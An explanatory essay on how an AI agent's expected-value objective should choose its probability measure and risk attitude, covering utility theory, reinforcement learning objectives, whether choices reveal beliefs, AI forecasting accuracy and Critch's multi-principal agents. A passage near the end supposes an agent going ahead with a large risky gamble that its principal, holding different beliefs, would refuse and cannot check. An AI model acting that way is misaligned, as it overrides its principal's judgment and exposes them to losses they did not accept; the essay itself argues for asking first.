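# Which probability measure and risk attitude an AI agent's objective should use

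## The parts of an expected-value objective

An expected-value objective is a rule for choosing among actions whose results are uncertain. An action's score is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability, and the agent chooses the action with the highest score. Economists have used versions of this rule since the eighteenth century, and Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes its modern form, expected utility theory, as a foundation that economics shares with present-day AI.

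To build an agent that "maximizes expected value", someone must specify what quantity counts as value, which probabilities to use in the average, and whether the agent should make any further allowance for risk. Without these details, two engineers can follow the same instruction exactly and build agents that make opposite choices. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the safety of an AI agent depends crucially on its goals and its beliefs. The quantity is part of the agent's goals and the probabilities are part of its beliefs, but the allowance for risk is harder to classify.

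### Two plans and three states

Decision theorists split a choice into acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be that affects the result and that the agent does not control. The act and the state together determine the outcome. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are getting wet and staying dry. The statistician Leonard Savage built the best-known theory of this kind in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that in Savage's theory, the agent has beliefs about states and desires about outcomes.

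A probability measure assigns probabilities, adding up to one, to all the ways things could turn out. When the numbers express how often an agent or modeller believes the outcomes occur, they form the physical measure, P for short. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on where the numbers come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists personal degrees of belief, objective chances, and the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants as possible readings. The expectation, or mean, of a payoff X is then the sum over states

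E[X] = Σ P(s) · X(s).

Suppose an agent can choose between two plans, with payoffs in, say, thousands of dollars. The safe plan pays 10 in every state. The risky plan pays 20 if things go well, 8 if they go poorly, and −60 in a disaster.

| | Good | Poor | Disaster | Mean under P | Mean under adverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky plan | 20 | 8 | −60 | 13 | 4.4 |
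| Physical measure P | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | |
| Adverse weights | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | | |
| Density (adverse weight ÷ P) | 0.79 | 1.20 | 3.00 | | |

Under P, the risky plan's mean is 14 + 2 − 3 = 13, so an agent that cares only about the mean takes it. Under the adverse weights, the mean is 11 + 2.4 − 9 = 4.4, so the agent takes the safe plan, even though the payoffs are the same. Moving from one row of probabilities to the other is a change of measure. It multiplies each state's probability by a ratio, called the density, and the ratios are chosen so that the new probabilities add up to one. A density can raise or lower a probability, but a state with probability zero under P keeps probability zero, so a change of measure cannot add a disaster that the modeller left out.

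The choice reverses before the probability of disaster trebles. If that probability rises from 5% while the other two states keep their relative proportions, the plans tie at about 8.9%. Forty past cases would contain two disasters on average at 5% and between three and four at 8.9%, so a modeller with forty cases could hardly tell whether the true probability is above or below 8.9%.

### From payoffs to utility

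The payoffs in the table are amounts, and the value an agent places on a payoff need not be proportional to its amount. The St. Petersburg game is the classic example. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The expected prize is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli argued that extra money is worth less to a player the more the player already has, so the average should be taken over the worth of the prizes instead of their dollar amounts. If worth grows as the logarithm of the prize, the game is as good as a sure $4.

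Utility is the modern name for worth in this sense: a number u(x) for each outcome x. Expected utility puts it in place of the raw payoff,

E[u(X)] = Σ P(s) · u(X(s)).

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok just as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. If the traveller's preferences over all such lotteries meet a short list of consistency conditions, we can assign every outcome a utility so that the traveller always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

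The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative spacing of outcomes on it is not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of rain is 60%. If carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, by 4.4 to 4. A designer who knows only how people rank outcomes therefore does not know enough to write a utility function for an agent that faces uncertainty.

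### Risk attitudes

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent considers exactly as good as the gamble. An agent is risk-neutral in a quantity if its certainty equivalent for gambles over that quantity equals the mean, risk-averse if it is below the mean, and risk-seeking if it is above. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives the example of an even chance of winning or losing £5,000, which has a mean of zero. A risk-neutral person is indifferent to this gamble, a risk-averse person refuses it and would still refuse if the prize were slightly larger, and a risk-seeking person accepts it. Within expected utility theory, the shape of the utility function determines the agent's risk attitude. A straight line gives risk neutrality. A concave curve, on which each further pound adds less utility than the last, gives risk aversion, and a convex curve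 gives risk seeking.

Suppose the agent with the two plans has a utility equal to the payoff for gains and three times the payoff for losses. That function is concave, with a kink at zero. The risky plan's utilities are 20, 8 and −180, and with the original probabilities its expected utility is 14 + 2 − 9 = 7. Its certainty equivalent is also 7, well below the mean of 13, so the agent chooses the safe plan. The agent is risk-averse in money but still maximizes expected utility.

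An expected-utility objective is also risk-neutral with respect to utility. As Stefánsson points out, an agent that follows the expected utility formula is indifferent between a gamble with expected utility x and a sure outcome with utility x. A description of an agent as risk-averse is incomplete unless it names the quantity. An AI that wants paperclips and is risk-neutral in paperclips will also be risk-neutral in money if money converts into paperclips at a fixed rate, but risk-averse in money if each further dollar buys fewer of them. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, aims for AIs that are risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, whatever they ultimately value. Such an AI would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would still be an expected-utility maximizer, because its risk aversion would come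 from a utility function with diminishing returns to resources.

Philosophers dispute whether the curve of a utility function captures everything people mean by risk aversion. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) retells Bengt Hansson's story about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves and turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. A decision analyst calls him risk-averse. He objects that he has trained himself out of any aversion to risk, and that he refused because a second and third copy would be almost useless to him. Someone else might refuse the same bet because they dislike gambling. The utility curve is the same in both cases, and many economists accept this because they want the curve only to represent choices, not to explain them.

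The economist Matthew Rabin showed that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse an even bet to win $105 or lose $100 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum at all. If the curvature of the utility function alone explains caution about small stakes, it also implies absurd caution about large ones. For people, this is mainly a problem in describing how they behave. The designer of an AI agent has to decide how to build in caution, because software can have both a utility function and a separate rule for risk, and the two may produce different behaviour as the stakes grow.

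### The usual objective in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent observes the state, which is the current situation of its environment, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a single number. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the state. The return is the total reward over an episode, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The usual objective is to find the policy π with the highest mean return, E[G | π], which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls an instance of maximizing expected utility. Language model training commonly uses the same kind of objective. For example, *When Do Multi-Agent Systems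 Outperform?* (2026) gives the objective as the expected reward of a whole answer, over a distribution of prompts and the answers that the model samples.

Each of the three open choices reappears in this formula. The quantity is the reward, and Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximizing the expected sum of rewards can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true of a goal. Preferences must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and one more. Adding the same step before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on that step. The paper treats the case where the goal is the agent's own separately from the more common case where a designer has the goal and the agent only receives the reward.

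The probabilities are easier to overlook. Murphy notes that the agent usually does not know the environment's distribution and learns from samples, so whoever chooses the samples also chooses the probability measure. A developer who trains a language model on prompts that rarely include dangerous requests gives those requests a small weight in the average, whether or not anyone thought of that weight as a forecast. The discount factor also implies a probability, because discounting by γ amounts to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step.

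An agent that maximizes mean return is risk-neutral in return. If it were trained on the payoffs in the table, with P as the frequency of the states, it would learn to take the risky plan and would lose 60 in one episode out of twenty. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, describes a general pattern of policies that do well on average but are highly unreliable in practice. Risk-sensitive methods replace the mean with a risk measure, a rule that turns the whole distribution of returns into one number. Changing the reward and still maximizing the mean does not always have the same effect. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. With a heavy enough penalty on variance, the best policy is to choose the reward that the agent did not receive first, which requires remembering the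 first reward. No reward that depends only on the latest step can train a risk-neutral agent to do this unless the state also records what came before.

### Belief, value or caution

Even if adverse weights reproduce an agent's refusal of the risky plan, an engineer cannot tell from this whether they represent the agent's beliefs, values or caution. If they are beliefs, the agent expects disaster 15% of the time. If they reflect values, the agent may accept that the probability of disaster is 5% but hold that a unit of payoff in a disaster matters 3.8 times as much as a unit in the good state, which is the ratio of the two densities. Market prices can carry weights of this sort, because people pay extra for money that arrives when money is scarce. If the weights express caution, the agent deliberately gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as in CVaR and the entropic risk measure.

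The difference matters most to the principal, the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models principal and agent as expected-utility maximizers who may differ in their beliefs alone or in their utilities as well. If the agent's 15% is a belief, it can be corrected using records. Two hundred comparable cases should contain about thirty disasters if the agent is right and about ten if P is right. If the weights are a value, records of past disasters are not evidence for or against them, and the principal has to decide whether to share that value or overrule it.

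A further bet can distinguish a cautious agent from one that holds the adverse weights as a belief or as a value. The bet is a contract that pays 100 in a disaster and nothing otherwise. Its mean is 5 under P and 15 under the adverse weights, so an agent that holds those weights as a belief or as a value prefers it to the safe plan's 10. A cautious agent that starts from P prefers the safe plan. Because the contract pays nothing in ordinary states, the cautious agent moves its extra weight to those states and values the contract at no more than 5.

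Belief and value are harder to tell apart, because raising a state's probability and raising the value of its outcomes have the same effect on the sum. Both kinds of agent buy the contract, refuse the risky plan, and make the same choice on every other bet over these three states.

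## Whether choices reveal beliefs separately from values

An observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot in general work out what the agent believes. This holds for any set of states, not only the three in the earlier example, because infinitely many combinations of probabilities and utilities give the same expected utility. To separate the two, the observer needs either an assumption about the agent or evidence besides its choices.

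### The same choices under different probabilities

Let P be a probability measure and let Q be any other measure that gives positive probability to the same states. Multiplying and dividing each term of the expected utility by Q(s) leaves the sum as it was:

E_P[u] = Σ P(s) · u(s) = Σ Q(s) · [u(s) · P(s)/Q(s)] = E_Q[u · dP/dQ].

Here dP/dQ is the density of P with respect to Q, which equals P(s)/Q(s) in state s. The right-hand side uses the probabilities of Q and multiplies the utility of every outcome in state s by this ratio.

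Suppose two states each have probability 0.5, and a plan has a utility of 10 in the first state and 4 in the second. Its expected utility is 5 + 2 = 7. If we change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, we can keep the expected utility the same by multiplying each utility by the ratio of its state's old probability to its new one. The ratios are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the utilities become 6.25 and 10, and the expected utility is still 5 + 2 = 7. A rival plan with utilities of 6 and 9 has an expected utility of 7.5 under the original probabilities. Under the new ones, its utilities become 3.75 and 22.5, and its expected utility is still 3 + 4.5 = 7.5, so it beats the first plan by 0.5 in both cases.

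The two descriptions differ on whether the original plan turns out better in state one or state two. Its values in those states are 10 and 4 under the first description, and 6.25 and 10 under the second. No choice can show which description is right, because the agent chooses between plans and does not choose the state.

Economists call utility state-dependent when the same outcome is worth different amounts in different states. This assumption is common in the economics of insurance, where money may matter more or less to a person when they are ill.

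### How Savage gets a single probability

Savage inferred beliefs from bets. If someone would rather win a prize in the event of rain than in the event of snow, Savage concluded that the person thinks rain more likely. This inference relies on two of his postulates. One requires, roughly, that a better prize stay better whichever possible event it comes with. The other requires that the person's ranking of events stay the same whatever the prize. Together with Savage's other conditions, they guarantee a utility function that does not depend on the state. Given that function, only one probability measure fits the person's choices.

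The economist Robert Aumann put a difficult case to Savage in a letter. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone offers him bets to find out how likely he thinks it is to succeed. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) works through four ways her death might change what money is worth to Mr. Smith. In all four, x dollars have a utility of x if she lives.

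| If she dies, Mr. Smith is | Utility of x dollars then | Success probability he believes | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | A ranking of events that changes with the prize |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | Her death has probability 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | Success has probability 2/3 |

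The cautious Mr. Smith would rather bet $100 on an event with probability 0.1 in which his wife lives than on her death, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 exceeds 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a $9 prize he prefers to bet on her death, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 exceeds 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. This reversal violates Savage's postulate about prizes, and the ascetic Mr. Smith violates the other postulate, so an observer would notice a problem in both cases. The devastated and downhearted versions satisfy every postulate, so an observer who applied Savage's method to them would infer a wrong probability without any sign of the error.

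In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded more generally that when preferences satisfy Savage's conditions, a state-independent utility function can represent them, but so can infinitely many state-dependent ones, each with its own probabilities. Choosing the state-independent function is a convention that no preference among acts can verify.

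They also used an example with two currencies to argue that the odds a person considers fair need not match that person's degrees of belief. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen, someone thinks the two rates are equally likely, and a dollar is worth the same to this person at either rate. For bets that pay in dollars, the person will consider odds of 50 to 50 fair. A yen is worth 1/100 of a dollar at the first rate and 1/150 at the second, so for bets that pay in yen, the fair odds are 60 to 40 in favor of the first rate. Both sets of odds are consistent, so an observer can't infer the person's beliefs from either one without already knowing which currency has a constant value for this person.

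Edi Karni concludes in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that Savage's probabilities do not give Bayesian statistics a behavioural foundation, because choices alone do not make them unique. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) finds more representations of the same preferences by letting the representation vary with the act as well as the state.

Savage answered Aumann by redescribing the outcomes. Mr. Smith would win "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than just "$50", and the utility of that outcome cannot vary with the state because the state is part of it. Baccelli objects that Mr. Smith would then have to rank impossible acts, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails. The redescription also makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although insurance economists have good uses for that concept.

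### Jeffrey, Bolker and the rotation

Even without the redescription, Savage's theory asks an agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including some that nobody could bring about. One example, from Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990), is a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, raises a similar objection and recommends a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker.

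In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory an agent ranks propositions, and "I do this" is a proposition like any other. Broome uses the example "I have a refreshing swim with friends", which divides into swimming with cramp and swimming without it. If a proposition A divides into A₁ and A₂ in this way, then

U(A) = [P(A₁) · U(A₁) + P(A₂) · U(A₂)] / P(A).

The utility of the swim is therefore the utility the agent expects if the swim takes place. If one swim in ten causes cramp and has a utility of −20, and the others have a utility of 10, the utility of the swim is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

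The agent in this theory never considers gambles with invented probabilities, so its preferences carry less information than in Savage's theory, and they leave the probabilities partly open. Bolker proved exactly how far. Set the utility scale so that a proposition that is certain to be true has a utility of 0. Then the pair

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + cU(A))

represents the same preferences as P and U, for any number c that keeps 1 + cU(A) positive for every proposition. The product of probability and utility is the same in both pairs.

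Nesov (2009), in *Bayesian Utility*, reached much the same result by treating the product of probability and utility as a second measure, which he called "shouldness". An event's expected utility is its shouldness divided by its probability, and new information updates both measures by the same rule. Nesov concluded that nothing is inherently "epistemic" about the probabilities, since one can mix the two measures without changing any preference. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski represented each event as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose height is its shouldness, so its slope is its utility. Rotating all the arrows together keeps them in the same order, provided they all still point to the right, but changes each event's probability and shouldness. Demski called this a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

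In Demski's example, a traveller at a fork in the road does not know which of two worlds they are in. In the first world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In the second, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The table applies Bolker's formulas with c = −0.5.

| | City (left, world 1) | Badlands (right, world 1) | Swamp (left, world 2) | Village (right, world 2) |
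|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Original utility | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| New probability | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| New utility | 2 | −0.67 | −0.4 | 0.67 |

Under the original numbers, going left has a utility of 0.25 and going right has −0.25. Under the new numbers, the utilities are 0.29 and −0.22, so the traveller still goes left. But his beliefs now depend oddly on his path. He originally gave world 1 a 50% chance whichever way he went, and now gives it 29% if he goes left and 67% if he goes right. An observer can reject the new numbers by assuming that the traveller doesn't treat his choice of path as evidence about the world.

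This freedom is much narrower than the freedom to rescale in Savage's theory. In the example, c must lie between −1 and 1. Any event exactly as good as the average has a utility of 0, so it keeps its probability. A coin toss that the traveller does not care about therefore still has a 50% chance of heads. If utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0 and the probabilities are unique. Broome remarks, however, that it is not clear what is special about the preferences of an agent with such utilities.

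### Is the choice of measure empty?

Nesov argues that choosing prior probabilities is part of specifying what an agent prefers. He does not go as far as saying that there is no fact about which measure an agent uses and that a designer need not choose one. He also shows that some probabilities do not fit some preferences. If a, b and c are equally probable and an agent prefers a to b and b to c, it must also prefer "a or c" to "b or c". An agent that ranks the three the same way but prefers "b or c" to "a or c" cannot regard them as equally probable.

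Learning looks like a more serious obstacle. *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?*, a short online note, imagines a startup founder who has a 10% chance of making $9 billion but would feel more comfortable with a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $0.9 billion either way. Then evidence arrives that is twice as likely if the startup is going to succeed. The 10% rises to about 18%, which makes the expected profit $1.64 billion. The 90% rises only to about 95%, but the founder would need a probability of 164% to get the same expected profit.

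But the founder has rescaled only the prize. A proper rescaling covers every outcome in a state, so a salary the founder could earn elsewhere must count for a ninth as much if the startup would have succeeded and nine times as much if it would have failed. With that correction, the founder compares the startup and the salary correctly both before and after seeing the evidence. An agent with the wrong probabilities can therefore still choose correctly after learning, as long as it adjusts all its utilities to match.

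In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the second agent's odds on state one are four times the first agent's. For the second agent to keep making the same choices as the first, its odds must stay four times as high however much the two agents learn. After a thousand cases, half of them in state one, the first agent gives state one a 50% chance in the next case and the second still gives it 80%. An agent that forecasts from past frequencies would lower its probability to 50%, and its choices would change if its utilities stayed the same. Evidence can therefore separate beliefs from values if we assume that the agent's forecasts follow the record, which is a reasonable assumption about most learners. According to the online note, nobody knows a better way to learn the right combination of probability and utility than to get each of them right separately.

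In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) studies how often a person makes each choice when the choices vary with what the person has learned. An observer who has these frequencies for two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other, can identify both the person's beliefs and their state-dependent utilities. One source is enough if the observer knows how its signals relate to the states.

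An agent's designer faces a different problem. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that people who apply decision theory often start from probabilities and utilities and calculate what to do, whereas the usual justifications of the theory start from preferences and work backwards. A designer who writes down a reward function has already fixed the utilities, so the choice of measure can change which plan is better. Suppose one plan has rewards of 10 in state one and 4 in state two, and the other has rewards of 6 and 9. With equal numbers of training episodes in each state, the second plan is better, by 7.5 to 7. If 80% of the episodes are in state one and the rewards stay the same, the first plan is better, by 8.8 to 6.6. A designer who wants to keep the original ranking despite the uneven sample can deliberately apply the same rescaling as before,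 multiplying the rewards by 0.625 in state one and 2.5 in state two.

This resolves the worry about the objective but not about the trained agent. Two designers with different probabilities give their agents the same objective if their rewards compensate for the difference. Nobody could tell from a trained network's behaviour which designer's probabilities it had learned, or whether it represents either set internally.

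### Inferring what a person believes

Baccelli holds that beliefs can be identified, but only with evidence beyond choices. The method comes from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler. Mr. Smith first places ordinary bets. He then compares hypothetical lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery fixes the chance of success, so his own opinion of the operation doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose the downhearted Mr. Smith says that, in a fifty-fifty lottery, an extra $10 if his wife lives is as good as an extra $20 if she dies. Money is then worth half as much to him if she dies. In his ordinary bets, he weights her survival and her death 2 to 1. Dividing this ratio by the 2 to 1 ratio in the value of money gives equal probabilities, which is what he believes.

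Nobody can offer Mr. Smith a real choice between his wife's certain survival and her certain death. He can only report which he would prefer, and many economists distrust such reports. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must rely on something like these reports when the person has no influence over the event. In later work, Baccelli (2019) argues that letting the person influence the event does not generally solve the problem either. The method can show that the devastated Mr. Smith ignores bets on his wife's death because money would mean nothing to him, but it cannot recover the probability he gives to her death.

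In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) proposes using a second event in which the person has no stake once the original state is settled. For Mr. Smith, this might be some detail of the hospital's records. Within each state, money has the same value to him whatever the records contain, so his bets reveal how likely he thinks the detail is if his wife lives and if she dies. Suppose he thinks it is 90% likely if she lives and 30% likely if she dies. If he also thinks it is 60% likely overall, he must give the operation a 50% chance of success, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Ordinary bets cannot reveal the 60%, because a bet on the detail alone can pay out whether his wife lives or dies, and money is worth different amounts to him in those two states.

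To predict which bets a person will take, an observer often needs to know only the product of probability and utility in each state. To use the person's beliefs, the observer must know the probabilities separately. Baccelli describes a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that money would no longer matter. The expert therefore bets against that candidate, and anyone who copied the bets would back a candidate the expert expects to lose. The economist Mononen warns that wrongly assuming state-independent utility can also lead to incorrect predictions.

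An AI system that advises people faces the same problem. Suppose a client will pay up to $20 for insurance that pays $100 in case of illness, and records show that 10% of similar people fall ill. The client may believe that the risk is 20%, or may know that it is 10% and value money 2.25 times as much when ill. In the first case the system should correct the client's estimate, and in the second it should help the client buy the insurance. Records of past purchases fit both explanations equally well, so the system should ask the client what the risk is, or show the client the 10% figure and see whether the most they would pay changes.

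## Whose beliefs the agent should use

An agent that has learned what its principal believes still has to decide whether to act on those beliefs. Agents and principals often assign different probabilities to the same outcome, and an agent may serve several people who disagree. In the earlier example, the safe plan always pays 10 and the risky plan pays 20, 8 or −60. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of disaster is 5%, while its principal thinks it is 15%.

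The table compares four sets of beliefs the agent could use. In the third row, the agent has read an inspection report that is three times as likely to appear if no disaster is coming as if one is, and it works out what the principal would believe after reading it. In the last row, the agent averages the principal's probabilities with those of a colleague who shares the agent's view.

| Beliefs | Good | Poor | Disaster | Mean of risky plan | Choice |
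|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 13 | Risky |
| The principal's | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 4.4 | Safe |
| The principal's, updated on the report | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 11.6 | Risky |
| Average of two people's | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.10 | 8.7 | Safe |

If the agent's forecasts are more accurate than the principal's, acting on them will serve the principal's goals better on average. Acting on the principal's beliefs makes the agent predictable, since the principal can work out which plans it will choose, but it ignores whatever the agent has learned. If the agent instead updates the principal's beliefs on its own evidence, it does what the principal would have asked for with the same information. But the agent has to know how the principal would interpret that evidence, and scarce evidence won't correct inaccurate initial beliefs. Pooling several people's beliefs spreads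 influence among them, and their errors may partly cancel.

### How accurate AI forecasts are

By 2026, AI systems had come close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots and found that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. For the spring round, Metaculus, which runs the contest, gave a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

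Individual bots did worse than teams of bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the spring, the top bot scored 4.51 points below the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below it. A designer deploying a single system should give more weight to the results for individual bots.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company, which has a commercial interest in superforecasting, says that language models have not matched its forecasters in work for clients, though it calls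 the sample small. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are close to competing with the best people on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not.

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, whose prices roughly pool traders' beliefs. According to *The copier line*, an August 2026 critique, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price, but it would have no price to copy on a question without a market.

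All these comparisons are between AI systems and elite forecasters, who are probably more accurate than most principals. A principal would therefore usually gain by deferring to a good AI system on questions such as how many cars a company will deliver this quarter. The evidence is much weaker for rare disasters. A contest with a few hundred questions can hardly show whether the events a system rates at 5% happen 5% or 9% of the time, and that difference is large enough to reverse the choice between the two plans.

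An agent can also have a good forecasting record and still be badly wrong about the plans it selects. A tournament's organizers choose the questions, but the agent chooses its own plans and tends to pick those it has overestimated. Suppose a hundred plans are each truly worth 9, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 14, so the agent will prefer it to a guaranteed 10.

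### Gambles the principal cannot check

A principal who believes disaster has a 15% probability would refuse the risky plan if asked. An agent that goes ahead exposes the principal to a loss of 60 based on a probability estimate that the principal cannot check. A good result would not show whose estimate was right, because the plan has an 85% chance of avoiding disaster even if the principal is right.

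Updating the principal's beliefs partly solves this. The principal can read the inspection report, question the inspector, and decide whether such a report really is three times as likely when no disaster is coming. But much of what a trained system knows comes from patterns in a very large body of data, and it may have no report to show. The agent has good reason to ask before taking a large, irreversible gamble that looks good only on its own beliefs. For small, repeated decisions, the principal can compare the agent's forecasts with the results and defer to the agent more as the record grows.

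### Principals who disagree

Suppose two people with different beliefs and goals share an agent. They will want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would raise one person's expected utility without lowering the other's. Each person calculates expected utility with their own probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved the form such a policy must take, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presented the result again as the Pareto-optimal control theorem.

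The proof starts by letting the two principals choose between policies at random. This makes the set of achievable pairs of expected utilities convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum

w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂]

for some weights that add up to one. Here E₁ is an expectation under the first principal's beliefs and U₁ is that principal's utility.

The next step treats the weights as probabilities. Imagine a hidden coin that lands on side 1 with probability w₁. If it does, the first principal is right about how the world works and only the first principal's utility counts. Otherwise the same holds for the second principal. The expected utility of a policy in this imaginary problem is exactly the weighted sum, so a Pareto-optimal policy is an ordinary optimal policy for it. An agent solving the problem would use its observations to learn about the coin by Bayes' rule. After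 observations o, it would choose the action a that maximizes

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a],

where P₁(o) is the probability that the first principal's beliefs gave to those observations, given what the agent had done.

The agent therefore judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the agent has seen. It also gives more weight to the interests of whoever predicted the observations better. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, one principal gives an event a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and the event occurs. The weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If the principals have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio never changes. In that special case, the agent maximizes a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities, as in an older theorem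 by the economist John Harsanyi.

Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The robot can follow this policy only if the weights it puts on their utilities shift. If the weight on Alice's utility is fixed, the robot always splits the cake when that weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and always gives the whole cake to the same person when it is outside that range.

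The shift settles a bet between Alice and Bob. Alice thinks a green cake is unlikely to appear, so she trades her share of it for Bob's share of a red one, and Bob also thinks he has the better side of the trade. As long as the agent could arrange another bet that both would accept, its policy is not yet Pareto-optimal.

### Whether the bet is fair

The argument for the bet is that both people accept it in advance, and each expects to do better than under an equal split. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and do not want to revise their own after learning that the other disagrees. Without that assumption, the bet can be a swindle. For example, if Alice has seen the baker's order and Bob does not know this, she is using the bet to take his cake. Critch also points out that people may have a reason to misreport their beliefs. Pareto optimality does not make the starting weights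 fair either, since a policy that ignores Bob completely is also Pareto-optimal.

Small differences in belief grow into large differences in priority. Suppose the agent sees 500 events of the same kind, and 300 of them turn out one way. Alice gave that result a probability of 60% each time, and Bob gave it 50%. If they started with equal weights, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is now 1.2³⁰⁰ × 0.8²⁰⁰, or more than 23,000 to 1. If Bob had instead started by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely and learned from the record, the ratio would be only about 18 to 1. People whose beliefs are both wrong and fixed therefore lose the most under this rule. But even a modest error can leave someone with almost no influence over later decisions that have nothing to do with the original disagreement. That person may then want to leave the arrangement, and Critch and Russell note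 that such contracts work only if the principals still uphold them after the bets are settled.

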